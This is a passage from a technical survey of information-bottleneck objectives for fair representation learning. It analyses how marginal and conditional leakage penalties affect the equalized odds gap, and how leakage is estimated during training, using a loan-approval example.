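−I(X;Z|S) + βI(X;Z), with β = γ/(1+γ).

The developer trains a decoder to reconstruct X from Z and S, then uses the decoder's error in place of the first term and the length of the code in place of the second. If Z is a string of bits determined by X, then I(X;Z) is the entropy of the string, which a second network can estimate.

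The same objective equals I(Z;S) − (1−β) I(X;Z), so it penalizes marginal leakage, I(Z;S). At β = 1, the objective is marginal leakage alone, and above 1 the best code is the same for everyone. Below 1, the objective rewards all information in Z that does not raise I(Z;S), including conditional leakage. Its effect on the equalized odds gap is therefore unpredictable, even when it removes marginal leakage.

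### Marginal penalties

When labels are available, the simplest marginal objective is to maximize

I(Z;Y) − βI(Z;S).

The first term keeps whatever predicts repayment, and the second removes whatever distinguishes the groups overall. Gupta and colleagues point out that the two terms conflict when repayment correlates with group, because some of the information about repayment is then also information about group. In their experiments, this conflict made it hard to reach low parity gaps at reasonable accuracy. They therefore proposed to maximize

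I(Z;Y|S) − βI(Z;S),

which rewards only the information about the label that a person's group does not already provide.

This makes sense for demographic parity, which was their stated target. Equalized odds, however, allows the representation to carry information about group that the label accounts for, so there is no conflict to remove. The new reward also has a side effect. Rearranging the chain rule from the first section,

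I(Z;S|Y) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;Y|S) − I(Z;Y),

gives I(Z;Y|S) = I(Z;Y) − I(Z;S) + I(Z;S|Y), so the second objective equals

I(Z;Y) − (1+β) I(Z;S) + I(Z;S|Y).

Training now maximizes a quantity in which conditional leakage has a plus sign. If two encoders have the same I(Z;Y) and I(Z;S), the one that violates equalized odds more scores higher on this objective.

The two example encoders show the effect. All values are in nats.

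| | Equal-approval encoder | Equal-error encoder |
|---|---|---|
| I(Z;Y) | 0.139 | 0.191 |
| I(Z;Y∣S) | 0.163 | 0.175 |
| I(Z;S) | 0 | 0.016 |
| I(Z;S∣Y) | 0.024 | 0 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0.225 | 0 |

With β = 1, the first objective is 0.139 for the equal-approval encoder and 0.175 for the equal-error encoder, so it selects the equal-error encoder. The second objective is 0.163 for the equal-approval encoder and 0.158 for the equal-error encoder, so it selects the equal-approval encoder, which has a gap of 0.225. The first objective also selects the equal-approval encoder once β exceeds 3.2, while the second does so from about 0.73. With either objective, a developer who raises β past its threshold to make the representation fairer increases the conditional leakage from zero to 0.024 nats.

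Gupta and colleagues mention the related problem that I(Z;Y|S) can be large even when Z alone gives no information about Y. The standard example is the exclusive-or relation, in which any two of three binary variables determine the third but none alone predicts another. They justify their choice by its performance in experiments.

Their implementation also departs from the formula. They split I(Z;S) into I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|S), as above, and found that doubling the weight on the second term worked better. Taken literally, this makes the penalty I(Z;S) − I(X;Z|S), which rewards detail about X as well as penalizing marginal leakage. By the same algebra, this strengthens the reward for conditional leakage.

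### The Conditional Fairness Bottleneck

*A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* adds compression to the marginal penalty. Its Conditional Fairness Bottleneck minimizes

I(Z;S) + I(X;Z|S,Y), subject to I(Z;Y|S) ≥ r.

The first term removes information about the group and the second removes residual detail. The constraint keeps at least r nats about the label beyond what S provides. With a multiplier λ ≥ 0 in place of the constraint, the objective is

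I(Z;S) + I(X;Z|S,Y) − λI(Z;Y|S).

Applying the chain rule to S before Y gives I(X;Z) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;Y|S) + I(X;Z|S,Y). The first two terms of the objective therefore equal I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y|S), and the whole objective becomes

I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y|S), with β = λ + 1.

This form is easier to train, because no term compares Z with S directly. In practice, the encoder network maps a person's data x to a point and adds Gaussian noise to produce z. A decoder network then receives both z and the person's group s, and predicts the label y. Training minimizes the average over people of

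D( p(z|x) ‖ q(z) ) − β ln q(y | z, s),

where q(z) is a fixed reference distribution and q(y | z, s) is the decoder's predicted probability of the true label. The divergence limits how much the code reveals about the person, and the logarithm rewards accurate prediction.

The ordinary variational information bottleneck has the same loss, except that its decoder receives only z. A developer who already uses it only has to give S to the decoder as well. As in *Fair Representations by Compression*, encoding S then lengthens the code without helping the decoder. After training, the developer discards this decoder and gives Z alone to downstream users. The encoder never needs S, so it still works when S is unavailable at decision time, unlike some earlier methods.

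But a decoder that receives S can also decode a code whose meaning depends on the group. In Hamman and Dutta's hiring example, Z = 1 means "qualified" in one group and "unqualified" in the other. The decoder can predict the label perfectly from Z and S, so I(Z;Y|S) takes its maximum value of 0.69 nats. A code that equals the label also reaches 0.69 nats, and I(X;Z) is 0.69 nats for both. The Conditional Fairness Bottleneck therefore gives the two codes the same score for every β, although the equalized odds gap is 0 for the code that equals the label and 1 for the group-dependent code.

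Expanding the objective gives the general case:

I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y|S) = I(X;Z|S,Y) + βI(Z;S) − (β−1) [ I(Z;Y) + I(Z;S|Y) ].

For β above 1, a nat of conditional leakage lowers the objective as much as a nat of information about the label does. The objective does not guarantee that training will either increase or reduce the gap. If both example encoders are deterministic, the Conditional Fairness Bottleneck scores the equal-error encoder better for every β ≥ 1, because that encoder keeps less residual information and has a higher I(Z;Y|S).

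*Debiasing Graph Representation Learning based on Information Bottleneck* (2024) applies the Conditional Fairness Bottleneck to graph data, so it has the same limitation. *Bottlenecks CLUB* (Razeghi, Calmon and colleagues, 2022) describes a broader family of objectives that trade complexity, I(X;Z), and leakage against usefulness. Usefulness can be measured against the label, which gives a supervised method, or against X itself, which gives one based on reconstruction. Leakage is I(Z;S) in every case, so changing the other terms does not produce a method for equalized odds.

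### Negative interaction information

*A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* reports this failure in its own results. On the Adult census data, with sex as the sensitive attribute, raising β from 1 to 50 increased both accuracy and the parity gap, as intended, but had no clear effect on the equalized odds gap. The paper's explanation is that the interaction information of the learned representation was negative. This quantity is

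I(Z;S;Y) = I(Z;S) − I(Z;S|Y).

If the interaction information is zero or positive, the conditional leakage I(Z;S|Y) is at most as large as the marginal leakage I(Z;S), so a low marginal leakage implies a low conditional leakage. If it is negative, the marginal leakage is no longer an upper bound on the conditional leakage. The interaction information is −0.024 nats for the equal-approval encoder and +0.016 nats for the equal-error encoder.

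An appendix to the paper restates the condition in terms of synergy. A marginal penalty also controls conditional leakage when Z and Y together reveal no more about S than the sum of what each reveals separately:

I(Z;S) + I(Y;S) ≥ I(Z,Y;S).

The appendix prints X where the algebra requires the label. On the COMPAS data, where S recorded whether a defendant was African American, the equalized odds gap did rise and fall with β. The paper states the belief that the interaction information was non-negative there, but warns against generalizing from the result.

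The condition is hard to rely on, because a successful marginal penalty tends to break it. Once I(Z;S) reaches zero, the interaction information equals −I(Z;S|Y), which is negative unless the conditional leakage is zero too. With a binary label and different base rates, both leakages can be zero only if Z is useless. To see this, suppose the conditional leakage is zero. Then every code z satisfies

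p(z|A) − p(z|B) = (base rate of A − base rate of B) × ( p(z|Y=1) − p(z|Y=0) ).

If the marginal leakage is also zero, the left-hand side is zero. Because the base rates differ, p(z|Y=1) must then equal p(z|Y=0) for every code, so Z carries no information about repayment.

Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026), in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, require zero marginal leakage. They maximize I(Z;Y) subject to I(Z;S) = 0 and I(X;Z) ≤ R. They impose the leakage constraint directly because a weighted penalty would require first finding the unknown multiplier that brings the leakage to zero. Their algorithm, for variables with finitely many values, updates blocks of variables in turn, and they prove that it converges under certain regularity conditions. But when the base rates differ, every useful solution to their problem violates equalized odds.

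### Conditional penalties

The most direct objective for equalized odds is to maximize

I(Z;Y) − βI(Z;S|Y).

This objective removes only the information about group that remains among people with the same label. A code that equals the label has the highest possible value, as it should, since a perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds. Of the two example encoders, the equal-error encoder has a value of 0.191 and the other has 0.139 − 0.024β, so the equal-error encoder scores higher for every β ≥ 0.

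Xu uses the same two quantities for the prediction and notes that they add up to a single total:

I(Ŷ;Y) + I(Ŷ;S|Y) = I(Ŷ;S,Y).

The information that a prediction carries about the label and the group together therefore splits into a useful part and a part that violates equalized odds, with no overlap. Under a marginal penalty, the information that the label and the group share counts as both.

Adding compression gives an objective to minimize:

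I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y) + κI(Z;S|Y) = (1+κ) I(Z;S|Y) + I(X;Z|S,Y) − (β−1) I(Z;Y).

This objective is a weighted version of Ghassami and colleagues' problem, which limits I(X;Z) and I(Z;S|Y). Unlike in the plain bottleneck, the developer can use κ to raise the penalty on conditional leakage without also raising the penalty on residual information. Compression is optional for equalized odds because residual information does not affect the gap, but it can reduce overfitting.

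The decoder recipe also has a counterpart here. Repeating the split I(Z;S) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|S) within each label gives

I(Z;S|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y) − I(X;Z|S,Y).

A decoder that reconstructs X from Z, the group S and the label Y can estimate the last term, so a developer can penalize conditional leakage without training a network to predict S. If the decoder received only Z and S, the penalty would again apply to marginal leakage.

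A penalty can also apply to the prediction instead of the representation. Xu adds I(Ŷ;S|Y) to the training loss and computes it from observed frequencies, which works when the label and the group are discrete. *FR-Train* (2020) instead expresses this quantity as the result of an optimization:

I(Ŷ;S|Y) = H(S|Y) + max E[ ln D(S | Ŷ, Y) ],

where the maximum is over all models D that guess the group from the prediction and the true label. This shows what an adversary for equalized odds needs as input: without Y, the same construction would measure marginal leakage. Both methods target the right criterion, but only for the classifier in training.

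### The Rényi Fair Information Bottleneck

*A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* proposes an equalized odds version of its own method in an appendix, without testing it. It replaces I(Z;S) with I(Z;S|Y) and keeps everything else:

minimize I(Z;S|Y) + I(X;Z|S,Y), subject to I(Z;Y|S) ≥ r.

Gronowski, Paul and colleagues (2022), in *Classification Utility, Fairness, and Compactness via Tunable Information Bottleneck and Rényi Measures*, add a separate reward for I(Z;Y). Their Rényi Fair Information Bottleneck minimizes

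I(Z;S|Y) + I(X;Z|S,Y) − λ₁I(Z;Y) − λ₂I(Z;Y|S).

The objective is meant to serve both equalized odds and demographic parity. The first term directly penalizes conditional leakage, I(Z;S|Y). The last term is meant to reduce marginal leakage, I(Z;S), indirectly. If I(Z;S|Y) is zero, then I(Z;S) = I(Z;Y) − I(Z;Y|S), so raising I(Z;Y|S) toward I(Z;Y) brings the marginal leakage toward zero. The method is named after the Rényi divergence used to bound the compression term, which generalizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence with an adjustable order α.

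The first two terms add up to I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y), so the objective simplifies to

I(X;Z) − β₁I(Z;Y) − β₂I(Z;Y|S), with β₁ = λ₁ + 1 and β₂ = λ₂.

Setting β₁ = 1 recovers the appendix version, and β₂ = 0 recovers the plain bottleneck. The simplification makes training easier, but it hides the effect on conditional leakage. Expanding I(Z;Y|S) gives

I(X;Z|S,Y) + (1−β₂) I(Z;S|Y) + β₂I(Z;S) − (β₁+β₂−1) I(Z;Y).

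The penalty on conditional leakage is thus largest at β₂ = 0, disappears at β₂ = 1 and becomes a reward above 1. Gronowski and colleagues expect a higher β₂ to favor demographic parity, which is consistent with the expansion. They also expect a higher β₁, relative to β₂, to favor equalized odds. The expansion does not support this, because β₁ affects only the reward for label information. Raising β₁ makes the penalty on conditional leakage smaller relative to that reward.

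A developer who wants equalized odds from this method should therefore keep β₂ well below 1 or add a κI(Z;S|Y) term. Actual training may behave somewhat differently because it optimizes bounds on these quantities.

### Limits instead of weights

A weight such as β has no direct meaning for a lender or a regulator, who would prefer to set a maximum leakage. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* allows this. Its basic version does not use labels and maximizes I(X;Z|S) subject to I(Z;S) < ε. For equalized odds, it adds a limit on I(Z;S|Y). The developer can estimate I(Z;S|Y) with a separate classifier of S for each label or with one classifier that takes the label as an input. The developer can also require Z to predict the label accurately.

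The method still uses multipliers, but adjusts them during training:

max over λ ≥ 0, min over encoders, of: −I(X;Z|S) + Σ λᵢ (Cᵢ − εᵢ),

where each Cᵢ is an estimated leakage and εᵢ is its limit. When a leakage exceeds its limit, its multiplier grows and the encoder has to reduce that leakage. When the leakage is below the limit, the multiplier shrinks. Earlier methods, including those of Zemel and of Madras and their colleagues, amount to approximate versions of the same problem with fixed multipliers. In one comparison on Adult with limits on several leakages, finding suitable fixed weights by repeated doubling took 12 times as much computation as one run with adjustable multipliers.

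The reward I(X;Z|S) includes conditional leakage, a weakness it shares with the other rewards that condition on S. The explicit limit on I(Z;S|Y) restricts this leakage. Without that limit, the method targets only demographic parity.

The limit ε must be small to guarantee a small equalized odds gap. The comparison on Adult limited conditional leakage to 0.1 nats, which allows a gap of up to 0.63 even when the groups are the same size and the labels are equally common. The measured gap, the sum of the differences in true- and false-positive rates, was much smaller, at 0.123. A developer should still derive ε from the acceptable gap and the class and group sizes rather than choose a round number. However, if ε is too small for the network, there may be no solution.

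The adjustable multipliers are also not guaranteed to find the best encoder within the limits. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* offers a proof that the problem with multipliers has the same optimum as the problem with limits if the encoder and decoder can be any distributions, but the proof shows only that the reconstruction loss is convex in each separately, which does not make it convex in both together. *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* shows that its closely related problem is not convex, so gradient descent may miss the optimum and a fixed weight may not correspond to the desired limit. In experiments, however, the multipliers did keep leakages within their limits.

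This method's encoder also receives S as an input, unlike the other encoders in this section. The guarantee for downstream classifiers still holds if I(Z;S|Y) is small, but the lender must know each applicant's group to compute Z. Z can also contain information about S that X lacks, so the compression limit has to apply to I(Z;X,S) and not just I(X;Z).

### Exact equalized odds and closed-form solutions

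When X takes finitely many values and the developer knows all the probabilities, it is possible to require zero conditional leakage exactly. For two groups, every code z must satisfy

Σ p(z|x) [ p(x|A,y) − p(x|B,y) ] = 0, summed over all x, for y = 0 and y = 1.

These equations are linear in the encoder p(z|x). They always have a useless solution, in which p(z|x) is the same for every x. A useful solution exists exactly when the difference between repayers and defaulters, p(x|Y=1) − p(x|Y=0), is not a weighted sum of the two bracketed group differences. If X has only three possible values, there is usually no useful solution. With four or more values, there usually is one, though the resulting code may carry little information about the label.

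For their closed-form solutions, Zamani and colleagues maximize I(Z;Y) under this requirement and two others: a compression limit, I(X;Z) ≤ r, and a limit that keeps the group distribution for every code close to the overall one:

Σ ( p(s|z) − p(s) )² / p(s) ≤ ε², summed over groups s, for every code z.

The last limit applies to each code separately. Mutual information is an average over codes, so if only that were limited, a rare code could reveal a person's group almost completely without raising the average much. *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) uses the same kind of constraint without the equalized odds condition.

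The derivation writes the group distribution for each code as a small shift from the overall distribution, p(s|z) = p(s) + εJ(s,z). Under the assumption that S and X are related only through Y, this shift determines how the label distribution changes for each code. For small ε, I(Z;Y) is then approximately proportional to the squared length of a vector after multiplication by a known matrix W. The best direction for the shift is the one that W stretches most. If σ is the corresponding stretch factor (a singular value of W) and the compression limit does not bind, a code with two equally likely values that shift in opposite directions achieves

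I(Z;Y) ≈ ½ε²σ².

For two groups, this is the optimum of the approximate problem. In the paper's numerical example, σ is 3.2 and the largest ε is 0.05, so the representation carries about 0.013 nats of information about the label, only 2% of the label's entropy.

As the first section explained, the assumption about S, X and Y makes the equalized odds constraint redundant. Only the limit on p(s|z), which concerns parity, restricts the encoder. The derivation also requires X, S and Y to have the same number of possible values, so with a binary label and two groups, there could be only two different applicant files. For real loan data, a developer would need one of the trained objectives with an explicit penalty or limit on I(Z;S|Y).

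### Comparison of the objectives

Each weight in the table is the coefficient on I(Z;S|Y) when the objective is written as a quantity to minimize and I(Z;Y), I(Z;S) and residual information are held fixed. If the weight is negative, increasing the conditional leakage I(Z;S|Y) lowers the objective.

| Objective | Criterion targeted | Weight on I(Z;S∣Y) | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck: minimize I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y) | None directly | 1 | X, Y |
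| *Fair Representations by Compression*: minimize −I(X;Z∣S) + βI(X;Z) | Demographic parity | β − 1, negative for β < 1 | X, S |
| Marginal penalty: maximize I(Z;Y) − βI(Z;S) | Demographic parity | 0 | X, Y, S |
| Gupta and colleagues: maximize I(Z;Y∣S) − βI(Z;S) | Demographic parity | −1 | X, Y, S |
| Conditional Fairness Bottleneck: minimize I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y∣S) | Demographic parity | 1 − β, negative for β > 1 | X, Y, S |
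| Zhong and colleagues: maximize I(Z;Y) with I(Z;S) = 0 and I(X;Z) ≤ R | Exact demographic parity | 0 | Known probabilities of X, Y, S |
| Rényi Fair Information Bottleneck: minimize I(X;Z) − β₁I(Z;Y) − β₂I(Z;Y∣S) | Both; mainly parity as β₂ grows | 1 − β₂ | X, Y, S |
| *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, extended version: maximize I(X;Z∣S) with a limit on I(Z;S∣Y) | Equalized odds, with parity optional | Adjusts during training | X, Y, S; also S at decision time |
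| Conditional penalty: maximize I(Z;Y) − βI(Z;S∣Y) | Equalized odds | β | X, Y, S |
| Penalty on the prediction: minimize prediction loss + βI(Ŷ;S∣Y) | Equalized odds for one classifier | Applies to Ŷ, not Z | X, Y, S |
| Zamani and colleagues: maximize I(Z;Y) with I(Z;S∣Y) = 0, I(X;Z) ≤ r and a limit on p(s∣z) | Exact equalized odds and approximate parity | Leakage is zero by assumption | Known probabilities, with S and X related only through Y |

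## Estimating leakage during training

For a neural encoder with a continuous code, I(X;Z), I(Z;Y) and I(Z;S|Y) cannot be computed exactly, so training relies on estimates. Some of these estimates can fall while the true leakage stays the same.

### Why the exact values are out of reach

For an applicant's file x, a typical Gaussian encoder computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension of the code, which together give p(z|x). But I(X;Z) compares p(z|x) with p(z), the distribution of codes over all applicants, and I(Z;S|Y) compares p(z|s,y) with p(z|y). The distributions p(z), p(z|s,y) and p(z|y) are averages of p(z|x) over a population of files whose distribution is unknown. Even if the training set stands in for the population, p(z) for the Adult census data is a mixture of about 30,000 Gaussians that changes after every training step. I(Z;Y) requires p(y|z), which depends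 on the same mixture.

Counting how often each code occurs with each group also fails to estimate I(Z;S). Two applicants almost never receive exactly the same continuous code, so each observed code belongs to one person and determines that person's group. The plug-in estimate would be H(S), or 0.693 nats for two groups of equal size, even if Z and S were independent.

*A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* therefore replaces the unknown distributions with trained models. These models are inexact, but the sign of the error is known.

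### Upper and lower bounds

Let q(y|z) be a network that predicts the label from the code. Then

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + E[ ln q(y|z) ] + E[ D( p(y|z) ‖ q(y|z) ) ].

The last term cannot be negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound. The middle term is the negative of the cross-entropy loss, and H(Y) does not depend on the encoder. If half of all applicants repay, H(Y) is 0.693 nats, so with a loss of 0.50 nats, Z carries at least 0.693 − 0.50 = 0.193 nats of information about repayment.

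A similar identity gives an upper bound on the compression term, with any fixed or trained distribution q(z) in place of p(z):

I(X;Z) = E[ D( p(z|x) ‖ q(z) ) ] − D( p(z) ‖ q(z) ) ≤ E[ D( p(z|x) ‖ q(z) ) ].

The encoder is trained to reduce the estimated leakage, so the estimate should be an upper bound. If training pushes an upper bound down to 0.01 nats, the leakage is at most 0.01 nats. An adversary that predicts S from Z supplies only a lower bound. Pushing that bound down to 0.01 nats does not limit the leakage, because the encoder may only have made the group harder for that particular adversary to recognize. A rewarded term such as I(Z;Y) needs a lower bound, so that a higher value guarantees more information.

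These bounds hold for expectations over the population. The value from a single batch is a sample average and can fall on either side.

### The Gaussian bound on I(X;Z)

The usual choice for q(z) is a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. The divergence for one applicant then has a closed form:

If the encoder p(z|x) is a Gaussian with mean μ and diagonal covariance σ², and q(z) is a standard normal, then the KL divergence between them is D( p(z|x) ‖ q(z) ) = Σ ½ ( μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ² ), where the sum is over the dimensions of the code.

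A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 contributes 0 nats, because every applicant with these values has the same distribution of codes. A dimension with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 contributes 0.82 nats. Averaging over the batch gives the estimate of I(X;Z).

Gupta and colleagues print this formula with (σ + μ)² instead of σ² + μ², an error that needs correcting before the formula is used. With μ = −1 and σ = 1, their version gives −0.5 nats, which is impossible because a divergence cannot be negative. The correct value is 0.5. The last line of their pseudocode also reverses the signs of the compression and contrastive terms relative to their objective.

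Training also requires gradients, but a random draw can't be differentiated. The standard solution is to draw ε from a standard normal distribution and compute z = μ + σε. The randomness is then in ε, so z is a differentiable function of the network's outputs. One draw per applicant per step is usually enough.

### Encoders without noise

For one applicant, the entropy of a Gaussian code with d dimensions is

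h(Z | X=x) = ½ ln( (2πe)^d × σ₁² × … × σ_d² ).

The mutual information I(X;Z) equals h(Z) − h(Z|X). As the noise goes to zero, h(Z|X) goes to minus infinity. If applicants' files vary continuously and their codes stay spread out, h(Z) remains finite, so I(X;Z) grows without limit. Each halving of the noise in one dimension adds about 0.693 nats. A noiseless continuous encoder can have infinite I(X;Z) because a real number with unlimited digits can store unlimited detail.

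If X has finitely many possible values, I(X;Z) cannot exceed H(X). The Gaussian bound still goes to infinity because any single point has zero probability under the reference distribution.

Leakage is never more than H(S), and we can't infer its size from an infinite I(X;Z). But an infinite I(X;Z) rules out computing leakage by subtracting one compression term from another, since both would be infinite.

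### From compression to leakage

Replacing p(z|y) with a model would turn I(Z;S|Y) into an average of D( p(z|s,y) ‖ q(z|y) ). This is an upper bound, but p(z|s,y) is itself an unknown mixture. Gupta and colleagues avoid the corresponding problem for marginal leakage with the decomposition from the previous section:

I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S).

Both terms on the right involve the known p(z|x). For equalized odds, the same step within each label gives

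I(Z;S|Y) = I(Z;X|Y) − I(Z;X|S,Y).

An upper bound on the difference requires an upper bound on I(Z;X|Y) and a lower bound on I(Z;X|S,Y). The Gaussian bound supplies the upper one, but each label should have its own reference distribution q(z|y), with a trained mean m and standard deviation v in each dimension:

I(Z;X|Y) ≤ E[ Σ ½ ( (σ² + (μ−m)²)/v² − 1 − ln(σ²/v²) ) ].

A single reference distribution for both labels would still give a valid upper bound on I(Z;X|Y), but the bound would be too high by at least I(Z;Y). Training would then also penalize information about repayment, which equalized odds allows the representation to keep.

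Subtracting two large numbers to get a small one magnifies any error. Suppose that, among repayers, the two groups are equally large and have one-dimensional codes. Within each group, the codes are normally distributed with variance 1, and the group means are 0.5 apart. The true-positive rates of any classifier on Z can then differ by at most 0.20 between the groups. The table varies the share of the variance due to the encoder's noise.

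| Noise variance σ² | Upper bound on I(Z;X) among repayers | I(Z;X∣S) among repayers | Estimated leakage | Estimate if the subtracted term is 2% too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.333 | 2.303 | 0.030 | 0.076 |
| 0.10 | 1.182 | 1.151 | 0.030 | 0.053 |
| 0.50 | 0.377 | 0.347 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

The leakage is the same in every row, but when there is little noise, a 2% error in the subtracted term more than doubles the estimate. Adding noise to the encoder makes the estimate more reliable, but the representation loses some detail.

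The decomposition also requires that the encoder use only X. If the encoder also receives S as a separate input, the right-hand side lacks the term I(Z;S|X), or I(Z;S|X,Y) in the conditional version. *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* compared its privacy method, whose encoder uses only X, with two earlier methods whose encoders also receive S. On Adult, a random forest recovered S from the codes with 60% to 64% accuracy when the encoder used only X, and with 79% to 95% accuracy when it also received S. Always guessing the larger group would give 67% accuracy. The paper suggests that the encoder's access to S explains the difference, though the methods also differ in other ways.

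### The reconstruction bound

One way to bound the subtracted term from below is to train a decoder that reconstructs the applicant's file from the code, the group and the label:

I(Z;X|S,Y) ≥ H(X|S,Y) + E[ ln q(x | z, s, y) ].

The better the reconstruction, the higher the bound.

The decoder must assign a probability to an entire file, which may contain an income, an occupation and dozens of other entries. *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* multiplies separate distributions for the entries, categorical for discrete ones and Gaussian for continuous ones. This treats the entries as independent given the decoder's inputs. If income and loan size still vary together, the decoder underestimates the subtracted term and so overestimates the leakage. A more flexible decoder reduces this error but takes more computation and data to train.

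A less obvious problem is that H(X|S,Y) is unknown. The penalty works without it, because it is constant and does not affect the gradients. But without a separate estimate of this entropy, the developer cannot read the leakage in nats from the training loss or check it against a limit ε.

### The contrastive bound

A contrastive estimator replaces reconstruction with a matching task. A network f(z, x, s, y) scores how well a code fits a file. For each applicant i, the developer takes the M people in the batch who have the same group and label as i, including i, and compares the score of i's own code with the average over all M codes:

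I(Z;X|S,Y) ≥ E[ ln( exp f(zᵢ, xᵢ, s, y) / ( (1/M) Σⱼ exp f(zⱼ, xᵢ, s, y) ) ) ].

If f gives every code the same score, the bound is zero. If it scores the right code much higher than the others, the fraction approaches M and the bound approaches ln M. The comparison codes must come from the same group and label as the right code. Otherwise f could identify the right code by group or repayment, and the estimate would count that information as residual detail.

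Gupta and colleagues developed this method for marginal leakage, drawing comparison codes from the same group regardless of label. Their scorer passes x through a small network, multiplies the result by a group-specific linear transformation of z, and applies a function that keeps exp f positive. A version for equalized odds needs a separate transformation for each combination of group and label.

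The scorer does not model the distribution of x, and the bound has no unknown constant. Gupta and colleagues compared the two bounds on Adult, with demographic parity as the target. The reconstruction bound gave high accuracy but large parity gaps, while the contrastive bound gave smaller gaps. They argue that a good reconstruction requires keeping most of the information in the file, whereas the scorer can work with a few high-level features.

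The drawback is that the estimate depends on batch size. The bound cannot exceed ln M, so the first row of the table above, where the subtracted term is 2.303 nats, needs at least 10 people in every combination of group and label, and in practice more. If one person in ten has the label and a minority makes up a tenth of those people, a batch of 256 contains only two or three minority members with the label. The bound for three people is at most 1.10 nats, so the estimated leakage is far too high for them. A person who is alone in their combination contributes zero to the subtracted term.

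Computation grows with the square of the number of people in each combination. Four combinations of 64 people each require 4 × 64² = 16,384 scores per training step, which is modest for a small scorer.

Gupta and colleagues double the weight on the subtracted term, which removes the guarantee. In the first row of the table, this gives 2.333 − 2 × 2.303 = −2.27 nats, but leakage cannot be negative.

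### The Rényi generalization

Gronowski and colleagues replace the Kullback-Leibler divergence in the compression term with the Rényi divergence of order α:

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α−1) × ln Σ P(z)^α Q(z)^(1−α).

For continuous codes, an integral replaces the sum. The divergence approaches the Kullback-Leibler divergence as α approaches 1, and it never decreases as α rises. For the dimension with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the divergence from a standard normal distribution is 0.62 nats at α = 0.5, 0.82 at α = 1, 0.98 at α = 2 and 1.14 at α = 5. Setting α = 1 gives an upper bound on I(X;Z), so larger values give looser upper bounds. For α > 1, the Gaussian formula requires σ² to be less than α/(α−1) when the reference variance is 1.

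Below 1, the divergence is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. For that range, Gronowski and colleagues switch to the Rényi cross-entropy,

H_α(P;Q) = 1/(1−α) × ln Σ P(z) Q(z)^(α−1),

which increases as α falls. In the same example at α = 0.5, it is 1.62 nats, twice the Kullback-Leibler value. The proof that it is an upper bound also requires h(Z|X=x) to be non-negative. Gronowski and colleagues write that their encoder meets this condition because its code has 64 dimensions, but the number of dimensions is irrelevant. The condition is that the geometric mean of the noise variances be at least 1/(2πe), or about 0.059. Their encoder keeps every variance below 1, which does not stop it from choosing much smaller ones.

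In their objective, α changes only the weight of compression relative to the other terms, which can help with tuning but does not target conditional leakage. When the compression term is part of a leakage estimate, α = 1 is the best choice, because a higher α adds error to the difference and a lower α can make the estimate smaller than the true leakage.

### Xu's plug-in estimator

Xu estimates the penalty on the prediction, I(Ŷ;S|Y), from batch averages, without these bounds or an extra network. One training step works as follows.

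1. Sort the batch by true label. Let n_y be the number of people with label y, out of B in total.
2. Within each label, average the model's predicted probabilities over each group. This gives p̂(ŷ|s,y). Averaging over everyone with the label gives p̂(ŷ|y).
3. Compute the divergence of each group's average from the pooled one, and weight it by the group's share of the label and the label's share of the batch:

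   Î = Σ_y (n_y/B) Σ_s p̂(s|y) D( p̂(ŷ|s,y) ‖ p̂(ŷ|y) ).

4. Measure how strongly the prediction loss and Î each respond to the network's last hidden layer, by averaging the lengths of their gradients over the batch. Call these lengths g₁ and g₂, treat them as constants, and minimize

   (1−λ) × (prediction loss)/g₁ + λ × Î/g₂.

If the batch is the 200 borrowers from the first section and the average predicted probabilities equal the approval rates there, Î is 0.0150 nats, the same as the conditional leakage of the approval decisions.

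The fourth step prevents the term with the larger gradient from dominating. Xu tested it on US census data with 20 occupations as labels and nine racial groups. Models trained without this step stayed near zero on both leakage and information about the label, and covered only a small part of the trade-off. Adding it led to much more informative predictions along a smooth curve.

As the model approaches equalized odds, the gradient of Î shrinks, but gradient balancing divides it by its length, which scales it back up. The penalty therefore stays at full strength even when most of what remains of Î is sampling noise. Unlike β, the weight λ also does not set how nats of leakage trade off against nats of label information.

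The main limitation is that the estimator controls leakage only in the model's own output. Since I(Ŷ;S|Y) is a lower bound on I(Z;S|Y), a bank that trains a new classifier on the last hidden layer has no guarantee that the new classifier's equalized odds gap will be small.

Even for the model's own decisions, two groups can have the same average predicted probability but different true-positive rates. Suppose every repayer in group A has a predicted probability of 0.6, while half of the repayers in group B have 0.9 and the other half 0.3. Both averages are 0.6, so the estimated leakage among repayers is zero. But if the lender approves everyone above 0.5, the true-positive rate is 100% in group A and 50% in group B. The soft estimate describes a lender who approves each applicant at random with the predicted probability, so a lender who uses a threshold has to check the resulting decisions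 separately.

The same calculation can protect downstream classifiers if Z has only a few possible values, as with the prototypes of Zemel and colleagues. The developer then averages the encoder's probabilities p(z|x) in the second step instead of the predicted labels. If the encoder draws each person's code at random from those probabilities, the result is an estimate of I(Z;S|Y) itself. A threshold does not cause the same problem here, because downstream users see only the drawn code.

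### Bias and batch size

Even if the predictions satisfy equalized odds exactly, the groups' averages in a finite batch will differ by chance. Divergences cannot be negative, so these differences do not cancel out, and the estimate is too high on average. For an estimator that counts definite predictions instead of averaging probabilities, Xu gives the leading term of the bias as

K_Y (K_U − 1)(K_S − 1) / (2B),

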